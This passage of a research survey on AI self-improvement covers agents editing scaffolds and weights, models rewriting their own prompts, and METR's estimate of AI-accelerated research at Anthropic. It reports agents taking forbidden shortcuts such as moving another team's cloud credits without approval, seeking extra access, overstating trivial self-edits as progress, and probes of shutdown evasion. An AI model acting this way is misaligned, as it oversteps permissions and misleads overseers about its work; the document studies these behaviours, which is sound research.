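| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

This is good evidence that the improver improved. The evolved meta agents were much better at building graders than the original, even though nobody had selected them for mathematics. Carrying over the task agent as well made almost no difference. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the new task, so practice at editing alone wasn't enough.

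Two further results make the advantage look smaller. The graders also started from zero because of their output format, so the table again combines learning the format with learning to grade. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues avoided this by starting with a good hand-built grader that already used the correct format. After 200 rounds with an evolved meta agent, accuracy on the full set of solutions rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The best new grader was better at recognising partly correct solutions, but a gain of 0.04 is much smaller than 0.63.

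The other result came from letting the hyperagents keep editing themselves. After 200 rounds, those that started with the evolved version reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience gave the evolved version a head start, but the simple version had nearly caught up by the end.

The hyperagents also did not reach self-sustaining acceleration, since progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible, and say their results "do not yet establish" self-accelerating improvement. They measured progress by round rather than by computing power. An evolved agent could make more calls to the model in each round, which may explain some of its faster progress.

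A smaller experiment let the system rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The system started with random choice and invented versions of several well-known search methods. Its average score across paper review and robot rewards was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the rule people had designed. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the system could write a better rule than its designers did.

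Hyperagents could edit more of the self-improvement loop than earlier agents could, but people still chose the tasks and decided what counted as success. Zhang and colleagues kept both fixed, partly for safety and partly to stop agents from raising their scores by changing the test.

### Changing the weights

All the agents so far changed their scaffolds. Ren and colleagues note that these changes are easier to reverse than changes to the foundation model, but that a better model can improve performance on many tasks. A system that could edit its weights directly might get that benefit without waiting for a training run.

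Fan, He and colleagues (2026) ran the most striking experiment of this kind, reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its marked answers to practice mathematics problems, and programming tools. They told it to reduce one kind of failure without lowering its accuracy, so again the aim came from people. They blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to write code that changed chosen weights and then compare its answers with and without the change.

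The main failure was that the model often didn't finish. In one session, with a tight limit on the length of its answers, it ran out of space 80.5% of the time, but 96% of the answers it completed were correct. The model first looked for a pattern in its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that it computes while processing text. It compared 20 answers that had finished with 20 that had run out of space, and took the average difference between them as a direction, *u*. It then weakened that direction slightly in two matrices (grids of weights) in one of its early layers:

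W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

The term u uᵀ W is the part of the matrix's output that lies along *u*, so the edit removes 5% of that part and leaves the rest unchanged. On 490 new problems, with a higher length limit and eight answers per problem, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

A later set of sessions added a check on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit an edit. The model submitted an edit in three of the first eight sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit added 0.5 to a single setting in every layer of a certain type, and accuracy on the 490 problems rose by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. Fewer answers ran out of space after this change. In one example, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit, but the edited model stopped and gave the right answer.

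This is a real and lasting improvement, and it requires no extra computing power per question. But the model also left fewer answers unfinished, and it could already solve most of the problems it finished. The edit seems mainly to have corrected a behavior that kept the model's score below its existing ability, much as a better file-editing tool raised the coding agents' scores.

The experiment also wasn't recursive. Fan and colleagues stress that accuracy only rose over the eight sessions, but each session started again from the original weights, so an edited model never made the next edit. The rising accuracy figure is therefore the best result so far from repeated attempts by the same editor. Fan and colleagues leave testing whether an edited model can work on itself to future research.

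*Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes programs that change its own weights, so each accepted change alters the model that writes the next one. Because repeated self-training can drift, the system accepts an edit only if it passes a fixed outside check on problems the editor never sees. The system meets the survey's standard for recursion, though a recursive process can still level off.

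Fan and colleagues also gave the model a damaged copy of itself, in which they had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise. The copy could solve none of the test problems. The undamaged model found a weight 1,397 times the typical size, identified the damaged matrix, and capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. The copy's accuracy recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. It would have recovered to 55.0% if the model had capped only the matrix it had identified.

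The repair also worked on tasks that weren't used to make it. On six sets of questions about images, the copy's average score rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, or 83% of the undamaged model's score. The repair helped with every kind of task because a single fault had harmed them all. But it only restored lost ability, and an intact model did the reasoning.

Smaller models of the same family did much worse with the same tools. One with 2 billion weights made no edit. Models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights added random noise to their weights, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. These are only a few sessions with one family of models, but they fit Yudkowsky's warning that a system needs a lot of intelligence before it can improve itself much.

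### What carries over to other work

A change to a system's program can raise its score by fitting the system to the test, by helping an existing model make better use of its abilities, or by making the system more capable across many kinds of task. The best way to tell these apart is to test the system again after changing something that was fixed while it was improving, such as the questions, the type of task or the model.

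A good part of a measured gain can disappear when only the test questions change. In the Polyglot run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to assess the agents, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller. Some of the difference was probably luck, because the best of 80 agents on a short test is likely to have had a few lucky results.

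*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses two scores to guard against this. An agent sees one while it works on a task, and an outer loop uses the other to decide which versions of the agent to keep. The agent can't directly optimise the second score, which makes it harder to pass by fitting the test. However, the tasks cover only some kinds of AI research, so a high score isn't evidence of ability in other fields.

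Agents had mixed results when tested on a different benchmark from the one they evolved on. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the one that evolved there, so its improvements seem to help with coding in general. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, where the starting agent had scored 20%. Most of its improvements were apparently of little use for SWE-bench tasks, which can require changes to several files in a large program, whereas most Polyglot exercises involve writing a single file.

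Zhang and colleagues also put other models inside the scaffold that had evolved on SWE-bench:

| Model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

All three models did better with the evolved scaffold, so it wasn't just exploiting the quirks of one of them. But the same code raised one model's score by 10 points and another's by about 40. The newer version of Claude did no better than the older one with the original scaffold but almost ten points better with the evolved one, so a poor scaffold can hide the difference between two models. How much the scaffold helps therefore depends on the model inside it, which gives some support to Ord's doubts about loops that change only the scaffold.

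Scaffolds can still add something the weights lack. The hyperagents recorded which variables the robot simulator accepted, which stopped their formulas from failing to run. That record was useful for a second task with the same robot but would not help with a medical question. Their practices of keeping notes and comparing results were more general, since they also helped to build the mathematics graders.

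By this standard, learning an output format only fits a system to its test, better editing tools make it a better programmer, and a better meta agent can help with several kinds of work. None of these experiments shows a system making itself more capable across most cognitive tasks, as an AGI improving its general intelligence would have to do. The weight edits come closest in method, but their largest gains came from finishing answers and repairing deliberate damage.

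Better training is the change most likely to produce a broad gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent like theirs could one day rewrite the program that trains its own foundation model, but they left this out because training such a model takes so much computing power. An agent couldn't try 80 versions in two weeks if each one required training a large model from scratch.

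## What models do when they are free to change themselves

In the experiments on scaffolds and weights, people told each system to improve itself and usually decided how many rounds it would get. The results show what a system can do when instructed. To learn whether a system wants to improve itself, researchers have to leave more of the decision to the model.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts. A *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation, so it is part of the scaffold. Every run began with an empty prompt. The model could draft a new one, test it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopt or discard it. It could declare itself finished at any point. Otherwise, the run normally ended after 20 versions.

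Stroganov gave the models one of three instructions in each run. In some runs they had no assigned goal and could do whatever they liked with the tools. In others they had to create a happier version of themselves, or a better version, and decide for themselves what "happier" or "better" meant. Each model did three runs under each instruction, for a total of 54.

### When the models stopped

The table shows how many runs each model ended by its own choice, and the share of its drafts that it rejected.

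| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | All runs | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 | 3.6% |
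| All models | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 31 of 54 | |

The instruction affected whether a model stopped, but the differences between models were larger. Both Claude models stopped in every run, usually within three versions, while GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine. The totals for each instruction understate its effect because they include the Claude models, which stopped regardless of what Stroganov asked. The other four models stopped in 9 of 12 runs with no goal, 3 of 12 when asked to become happier and 1 of 12 when asked to become better.

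Models that hadn't declared themselves finished when their runs ended might have done so later. Most of these runs reached the 20-version limit, and Grok-4's three attempts to become better ended at version 18 or 19 because they had become too long for the model to take in. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run by hand to version 101 to see whether the model would ever finish, and it still hadn't declared itself finished.

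### Whether the edits helped

Claude Opus adopted 25 of the 88 drafts it wrote, while GPT-4o adopted 243 of 252. The Claude models also tested each version in 14 to 18 conversations, compared with fewer than three for GPT-4o. Careful checking might explain why the Claude models stopped early, but Gemini rejected almost half of its drafts and still rarely stopped. Grok-4 is also an exception, because it repeated test questions from earlier rounds more often than any other model and never stopped when asked to become better.

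Many of the changes the models adopted were tiny or cosmetic. Between versions 49 and 50 of its longest run, GPT-4o kept the same eight sections and mostly swapped adjectives, replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering". It described the result as a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 once added the words "health literacy" to a list and called this "a genuine step forward".

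Stroganov checked a sample of the changes with a blind comparison. The sample came from the runs in which models tried to become better, excluding those of Gemini-3 Pro, which Google no longer offered. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions with the old prompt and again with the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged which answer was better without being told which prompt had produced which. It judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed.

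| Model | New prompt won | Old prompt won | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Over all 76 comparisons, the new prompt won 18 times and the old one 16 times. Most of the benefit came from a model's first prompt. In the 16 comparisons where the old prompt was empty, the new one won nine and lost five. In the other 60, where the model had written both prompts, the newer one won nine and lost eleven. GPT-5.1 did worst. Its prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more focused answers the model gave with the older prompt.

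GPT-4o must have been choosing by position. A judge that guessed at random would give matching verdicts about half the time, so its chance of 20 mismatches in a row would be about one in a million. The answers may have been equally good, as Stroganov concludes, or GPT-4o may be bad at comparing its own answers. A second round of judging by GPT-4o without a system prompt can't settle this, because the judge has the same weakness. Settling it would take a different judge or a test with known answers.

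The models made a related mistake by ignoring chance variation in answers. A language model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time, so one conversation is weak evidence that a new prompt is better. Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes and explanations and found none that allowed for this. The Claude models' evidence for stopping was as weak as the other models' evidence for continuing.

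### What a run without a goal can test

All 18 runs without a goal produced at least one new prompt. Two GPT-4o runs and one Gemini run continued to the limit. Because nobody had asked for improvement, these results can look like evidence of a drive to self-improve.

But Omohundro argues that a system improves itself because this helps with some other goal, and here the models had no other goal. Stroganov also gave them only tools for editing and testing prompts, and suggested that they could modify their prompts "in ways that seem interesting". A model that took up the suggestion, or that tends to use whatever tools it has, would behave the same way. Models that were told to become better were just following instructions when they kept editing.

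Stopping is equally ambiguous, because all three of Stroganov's instructions told the models that they were free to stop, so a model that stopped at once was also doing as it was told. The results also don't support Salib's prediction that AIs would refuse to improve themselves. Every run adopted at least one change. The Claude models typically explained that they stopped because they had found no evidence that further editing would help, and they didn't describe the next version as a threat.

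The prompts contain little sign of the other aims that theorists expect. Stroganov searched the 134 prompts from the runs without a goal for phrases such as "acquire resources" and "resist shutdown" and found none, though this covers only what the models wrote down. The models also did little to preserve the values they had written down. In 22 of the 54 runs, they removed all the vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier prompt had contained. Claude Sonnet cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." A model's weights still shape its behaviour after the words are gone, so these changes aren't necessarily goal drift.

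The weights never changed, so the study doesn't show whether a model would retrain itself. With only three runs per condition, one different outcome would change a model's stopping rate under a given instruction by about 33 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced all six. The finding most likely to last is that a model can keep editing itself and reporting progress without getting better.

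### Restlessness on request

A few sentences of instruction can give a model a preference for constant improvement. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short statements about how to choose their next change. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5, improved a *solver*, a program that performs one task, and the tools around it. They couldn't change their own model or scaffold. Each run had 15 sessions, and each session started from the code saved in the previous one.

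The difference between two of the statements resembles the difference between GPT-4o and the Claude models. In the "openness" statement, Liang and colleagues told agents to prefer bold transformations and to regard "good enough" as failure. In the "conservation" statement, they told agents to take the smallest well-tested step and to treat a solved problem as done. Control agents read only that they had no inherent values.

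In one task, the solver had to draw a boundary in the sea that enclosed many mackerel and few sardines. Openness agents scored 571,927 on average, the controls 550,220 and conservation agents 511,544. All ten openness runs scored higher than every conservation run. All the openness agents moved to methods that could search regions of almost any shape, while all the conservation agents stayed with a simpler column-by-column search.

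Across all six tasks, a randomly chosen openness run beat a randomly chosen conservation run about 79% of the time. But the two kinds of run did about equally well at the sliding-tile game 2048, where even an irrelevant passage about evening light and birdsong lowered scores significantly. The advantage also disappeared when Liang and colleagues used Claude Haiku, a cheaper and weaker model.

They then repeated the mackerel task and let the agents rewrite their value statements. The openness agents' average fell to 557,242 and the conservation agents' rose to 536,851, so the gap between the two shrank by about two-thirds. On a preliminary reading, most of the new statements were longer and much more specific to the task. The agents seem to have used the statements more like working notes than final goals. An agent that held its statement as a final goal would have had a reason to protect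 it, as the realistic agents in Everitt and colleagues' model did.

If about 130 words of instructions can make an agent keep looking for the next transformation, then persistence alone is poor evidence of a drive to improve itself. Training could instil the same habit without a written instruction. Inventive methods are also poor evidence. Zhang and colleagues stress that their hyperagents developed ways of improving themselves that nobody had told them to create, but the agents were following an instruction to modify their code.

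### Tests of behaviour that nobody asked for

A better test would give a model some other job and see whether it improved itself along the way. A search of preprints from 2026 found no such experiment, but it didn't cover AI companies' own safety reports or the news, so one may exist. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists self-improvement among the standard instrumental goals, along with self-protection and acquiring resources, but researchers have mostly tested the others.

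In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models maintain a Linux computer and looked for power-seeking beyond what the work required, such as models giving themselves extra access. After correction for the AI judge's errors, the rates ranged from zero to about 5.6% of tasks. When the researchers explicitly told one model to seek power, the judge detected power-seeking in all 40 runs, so the low rates are probably not due to the judge missing obvious cases.

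Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest rate, could see a list of upcoming tasks and often started the next one without being asked, guessing from the title what the task involved. The judge could interpret this as the model trying to extend its reach, but Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this behavior to confusion.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, did more to separate the possible causes. They gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud services were about to run out of credit, and the agent could take credits from another team without the required approval. The researchers varied whether the shortcut was allowed, whether it was useful and whether the official procedure could succeed.

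| Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs that used the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, useful | Works | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, useful | Blocked | 17.6% |
| Allowed, useful | Works | 8.1% |
| Allowed, useless | Works | 0.5% |

Permission was the same in the last two rows, so the fall from 8.1% to 0.5% suggests that the models took the shortcut partly because it helped. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. Models also responded differently when the official procedure was blocked. In the cloud-credit task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from the other team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

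None of the seven tasks measures self-improvement. In the closest one, an agent that handles support tickets could leave hidden notes for its own future sessions. The notes would change the information available in later sessions, but the researchers designed the task to test continuity rather than a search for greater ability. This task and three others together produced only 13 of the study's 86 cases.

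More training doesn't seem to steadily strengthen such tendencies. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested one small model at 16 points during its later training, which included a long stage of learning from problems with checkable answers. Their 76 test questions covered behaviour such as evading shutdown and making copies of itself, but again not self-improvement. The share of answers that showed instrumental reasoning rose from 25% to 38% before that stage began, peaked at 46% early in the stage, and fell to 12% by the end. These figures are rough, because two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at the peak. They also describe what the model wrote, which may differ from what it would do.

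### Telling a drive from obedience or habit

The method of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could be adapted to study self-improvement. Suppose a company asks an agent to sort 10,000 invoices. The agent is able and allowed to edit its own scaffold, but the job doesn't require it. The table shows whether the agent would edit its scaffold if a single tendency governed its behaviour.

| Situation | Obedience | Habit | Instrumental drive |
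|---|---|---|---|
| Told to improve itself, but this would not help with the invoices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Not told to, and an edit would save days | No | Yes | Yes |
| Not told to, and an edit would not help | No | Yes | No |
| Not told to, and a ready-made tool would save as much time with less effort | No | Yes | No |

The sign of an instrumental drive is that the agent improves itself without being asked, but only when this is the best way to get the job done. A system that valued improvement for its own sake would edit itself in every case, and so would one acting out of habit, so this test couldn't tell them apart. The agent's explanation of its choice would be useful supporting evidence, but it might not describe the real cause.

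A well-trained habit could produce the same pattern. Developers reward coding agents for building tools when a job is large, and an agent might learn to do so without working out whether a tool is worth building. Researchers could make this explanation less likely by offering a kind of improvement that training probably didn't reward. Omohundro's claim is about almost any goal, so they would also need to see the pattern in very different jobs, such as translation and scheduling. An agent that improves itself only when it writes software would support a much narrower claim.

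Even then, an agent that edits itself with permission may be doing what its employer would want. Forbidding the edit would show how strong the agent's drive to change itself is. If the agent understood the ban and still edited itself, but only when the edit helped, obedience couldn't explain its behavior. Researchers would need to run this test both with and without a permitted way to finish the job, because blocking the official procedure raised the use of forbidden shortcuts about ninefold.

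They would also need a lot of runs. Each percentage in the shortcut table is based on 210 attempts. If an agent never edited itself in that many attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.4%. At that rate, a company that ran a million such jobs would see about 14,000 cases.

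## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

An AI company can use its models to speed up its research whether or not they have any drive to improve themselves, because people tell them what to do. The best evidence of such a speedup comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in California that tests AI models. Anthropic let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

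### Two years of progress in one

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) briefly summarizes METR's assessment, including its main figures. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it rose after that.

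| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent speed-up look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would distort a comparison that mixes models from different companies.

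The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump in the spring of 2026, with progress at the old pace before and after it. Including Anthropic's recent internal models makes that explanation hard to defend.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that's right and progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

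People still do the most important work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen early signs that this could change soon.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing evidence. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own staff disagreed about some of them.

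Outsiders can therefore examine the case for the doubling much better than the case that AI caused it. The public version omits most of METR's reasons for crediting AI and most of its analysis of bottlenecks. METR did report finding no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause of the faster progress.

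In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up progress significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less definite in a private version of the report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

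At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its stock market listing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. It based this on the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

The policy allows this, since it counts an expected doubling as much as an observed one. But it means Anthropic's statement doesn't confirm METR's estimate. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the observed speed-up had already crossed the threshold. The two comparisons also use different baselines. METR used the average pace over nineteen months, while the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained pace before AI helped much, which could be harder to double.

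### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's best-known figure comes from *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that contributors were merging eight times as much finished code into the company's shared program per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Research would be going eight times as fast if it consisted only of writing code and every line were as useful as before.

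The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much faster the researchers had really become. He divided their work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. In his simplest model, the two matter equally, and

research output = √(code × other work)

Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research.

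That model assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate degree. Kwa varied this assumption using σ, the elasticity of substitution that economists use for labour and computing power, and found that the result hardly changed. The table applies his formula to researchers who spent half their time coding before AI.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Total speed-up |
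|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If code can't replace much other work, researchers soon have all the code they need and spend their time elsewhere, so they would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast. If code replaces other work easily, they spend most of their day coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce the same increase. Either way, an eightfold rise in code implies that the researchers work a little under three times as fast overall.

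The result depends much more on whether a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. AI tends to write longer programs for the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks. AI also makes it easy to produce code that nobody would have bothered to write before, such as an extra chart or a tool for a single afternoon. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that half of it might have very little value. The eightfold rise would then shrink to about 2.7-fold, and the speed-up to about 1.6-fold.

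Kwa thought that unlikely, and his central estimate was around 2.5. He also assumed that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, but they might instead write more code because it has become more fun or because their company tracks how much they write.

Favaro and Clark also compared human researchers' research decisions with Claude's. These decisions are closer to what limits progress than the volume of code is. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

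### Asking the researchers

A company could also ask its staff how much AI helps them. Engineers surveyed for the Mythos Preview launch estimated a boost of about four times, and Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff now informally estimate about twelve times.

METR has reason to distrust such answers. In early 2025, it ran a randomised trial comparing experienced programmers' work with and without AI tools. Their tasks took 19% longer with the tools, yet they believed that AI had made them faster. Models have improved enormously since then, so the trial is a poor guide to how much AI helps now, but it is still good evidence that people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up.

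Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on a staff survey. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size and to the framing and coarseness of its questions. METR concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research.

Even an accurate answer about speed may not show how much more valuable the work has become. In its own survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, meaning what workers or their managers would find worthwhile. For example, an engineer might use AI to finish ten small analyses in a morning instead of two working weeks, about a twentyfold speedup. But if she would have skipped nine of them without AI, the morning's work may be worth only a little more than before.

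### From faster people to faster progress

Speeding up researchers doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount. Cotra used METR's estimate to work out how much faster researchers would have to be for progress to double.

Models improve because companies use more training compute and find better algorithms. Suppose each of these contributes one tripling a year, for a total of two. Doubling the speed of progress would take four triplings a year. If training compute still contributed only one, algorithms would have to contribute three, so they would have to improve three times as fast. Using somewhat different assumptions, Cotra estimated that they would have to improve two to three times as fast.

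Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as people. If both matter equally and the computing power for experiments is fixed, making this research three times as productive takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range of two to three times the productivity therefore requires four to nine times the labour. She raised the labour estimate to about ten times, because researchers who work faster use up the easier ideas faster and then need still more labour to keep up their new pace.

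This is roughly what Anthropic's staff report, but the agreement isn't strong evidence. Cotra stressed that her figure was very uncertain, and self-reports like these have been badly wrong before. Kwa's 2.5 is much lower, though it dates from July and assumes that AI helps only with coding. If both estimates were right for their time, the researchers would have sped up about fourfold in a few months. It seems more likely that at least one estimate is fairly inaccurate, or that METR's doubling is an overestimate.

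### Adding up the feedback loops

None of these figures shows whether the acceleration could sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues devised a test for this using *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. If 1% more advertising brings a shop 0.5% more customers, the elasticity of customers with respect to advertising is 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain of effects, so if 1% more customers brings 0.8% more profit, 1% more advertising raises profit by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4%.

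Some chains lead back to where they began. In the model, better algorithms affect the search for further algorithms in two ways:

- **Directly.** Earlier discoveries provide tools and ideas for new ones, but they also use up the easy ones.
- **Through capability.** Better algorithms produce a more capable model, and that model helps with the research. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop.

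The test is to multiply the elasticities along each loop, add the products and see whether the total is above 1. If it is, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by more than 1%, so the percentage growth rate rises even without more researchers or computers. If the total is below 1, each improvement makes the next percentage gain take longer.

In the simpler growth equation, the returns exponent, *r*, is the sum of the contributions from the direct loop and AI labour. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.25, the direct loop contributes 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which on its own would mean that progress slows down. AI labour contributes another 0.75, and the total of 1.5 means that progress accelerates. The newer test is more flexible because it doesn't assume that these numbers stay constant, or that a better model is equivalent to more of the same researchers.

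A fuller version of the test adds loops through the economy. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues left these loops out when they put numbers into the test, partly because they expect the loops to be slower.

### Fifteen per cent against nine

In past data from the Epoch index, doubling either the efficiency of the algorithms or the training compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.

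Cunningham and colleagues then assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year. If so, effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress at a steady percentage rate. So if the algorithms become twice as good, and nobody hires more people or buys more computers, the better model has to double the research effort by itself to maintain that rate. Spread over 4.5 points, that doubling is roughly 15% per point, which is the paper's threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to pass the test, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

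The estimate of the actual gain is cruder. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies from that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. If it now makes them four times as fast, as the Mythos Preview survey suggested, the gain per point is about 9% (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). Passing the test over the whole period would have required research productivity to rise about twelvefold.

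Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a "rough back-of-the-envelope calculation" that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. Different values for several of the inputs could change that answer.

**The fourfold figure is probably too high.** It is self-reported and covers tasks that people do with AI. Research also depends on computing power, which AI doesn't increase in the same way, so the true gain per point may be below 9%.

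**Algorithms may be improving faster than the calculation assumes.** The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms, across all the stages of making a model, become ten times as efficient every year. Using that figure with everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would exceed.

Research effort may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If companies put in much more effort for the same progress, the threshold rises again.

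**Better algorithms may need bigger computers.** The calculation treats better algorithms and more computing power as interchangeable. If many algorithmic improvements work only at large scale, they would achieve less once computing power stopped growing.

**The 9% gain per point is an average over sixteen points, so later gains could be larger.** Suppose AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast over the first ten points, and 4 times as fast by the end of the remaining six. The average would still be about 9%, but the gain per point would rise from about 4% to about 18%, which is above the threshold.

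That last possibility matters most, because there is good reason to think the gain per point has been increasing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. At Anthropic, code output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after. OpenAI's 100-fold rise suggests that its researchers found coding models much more worthwhile to run than six months earlier.

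The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff now report doesn't show that the company has passed the threshold, even though it equals the rise the test would have required. The staff were describing their own speed, not the company's total research effort. Their figure is also for newer internal models, and the required rise doubles with every further 4.5 points on the index. Still, the calculation dates from September and uses figures from the spring, so it can't rule out that Anthropic has passed the threshold since.

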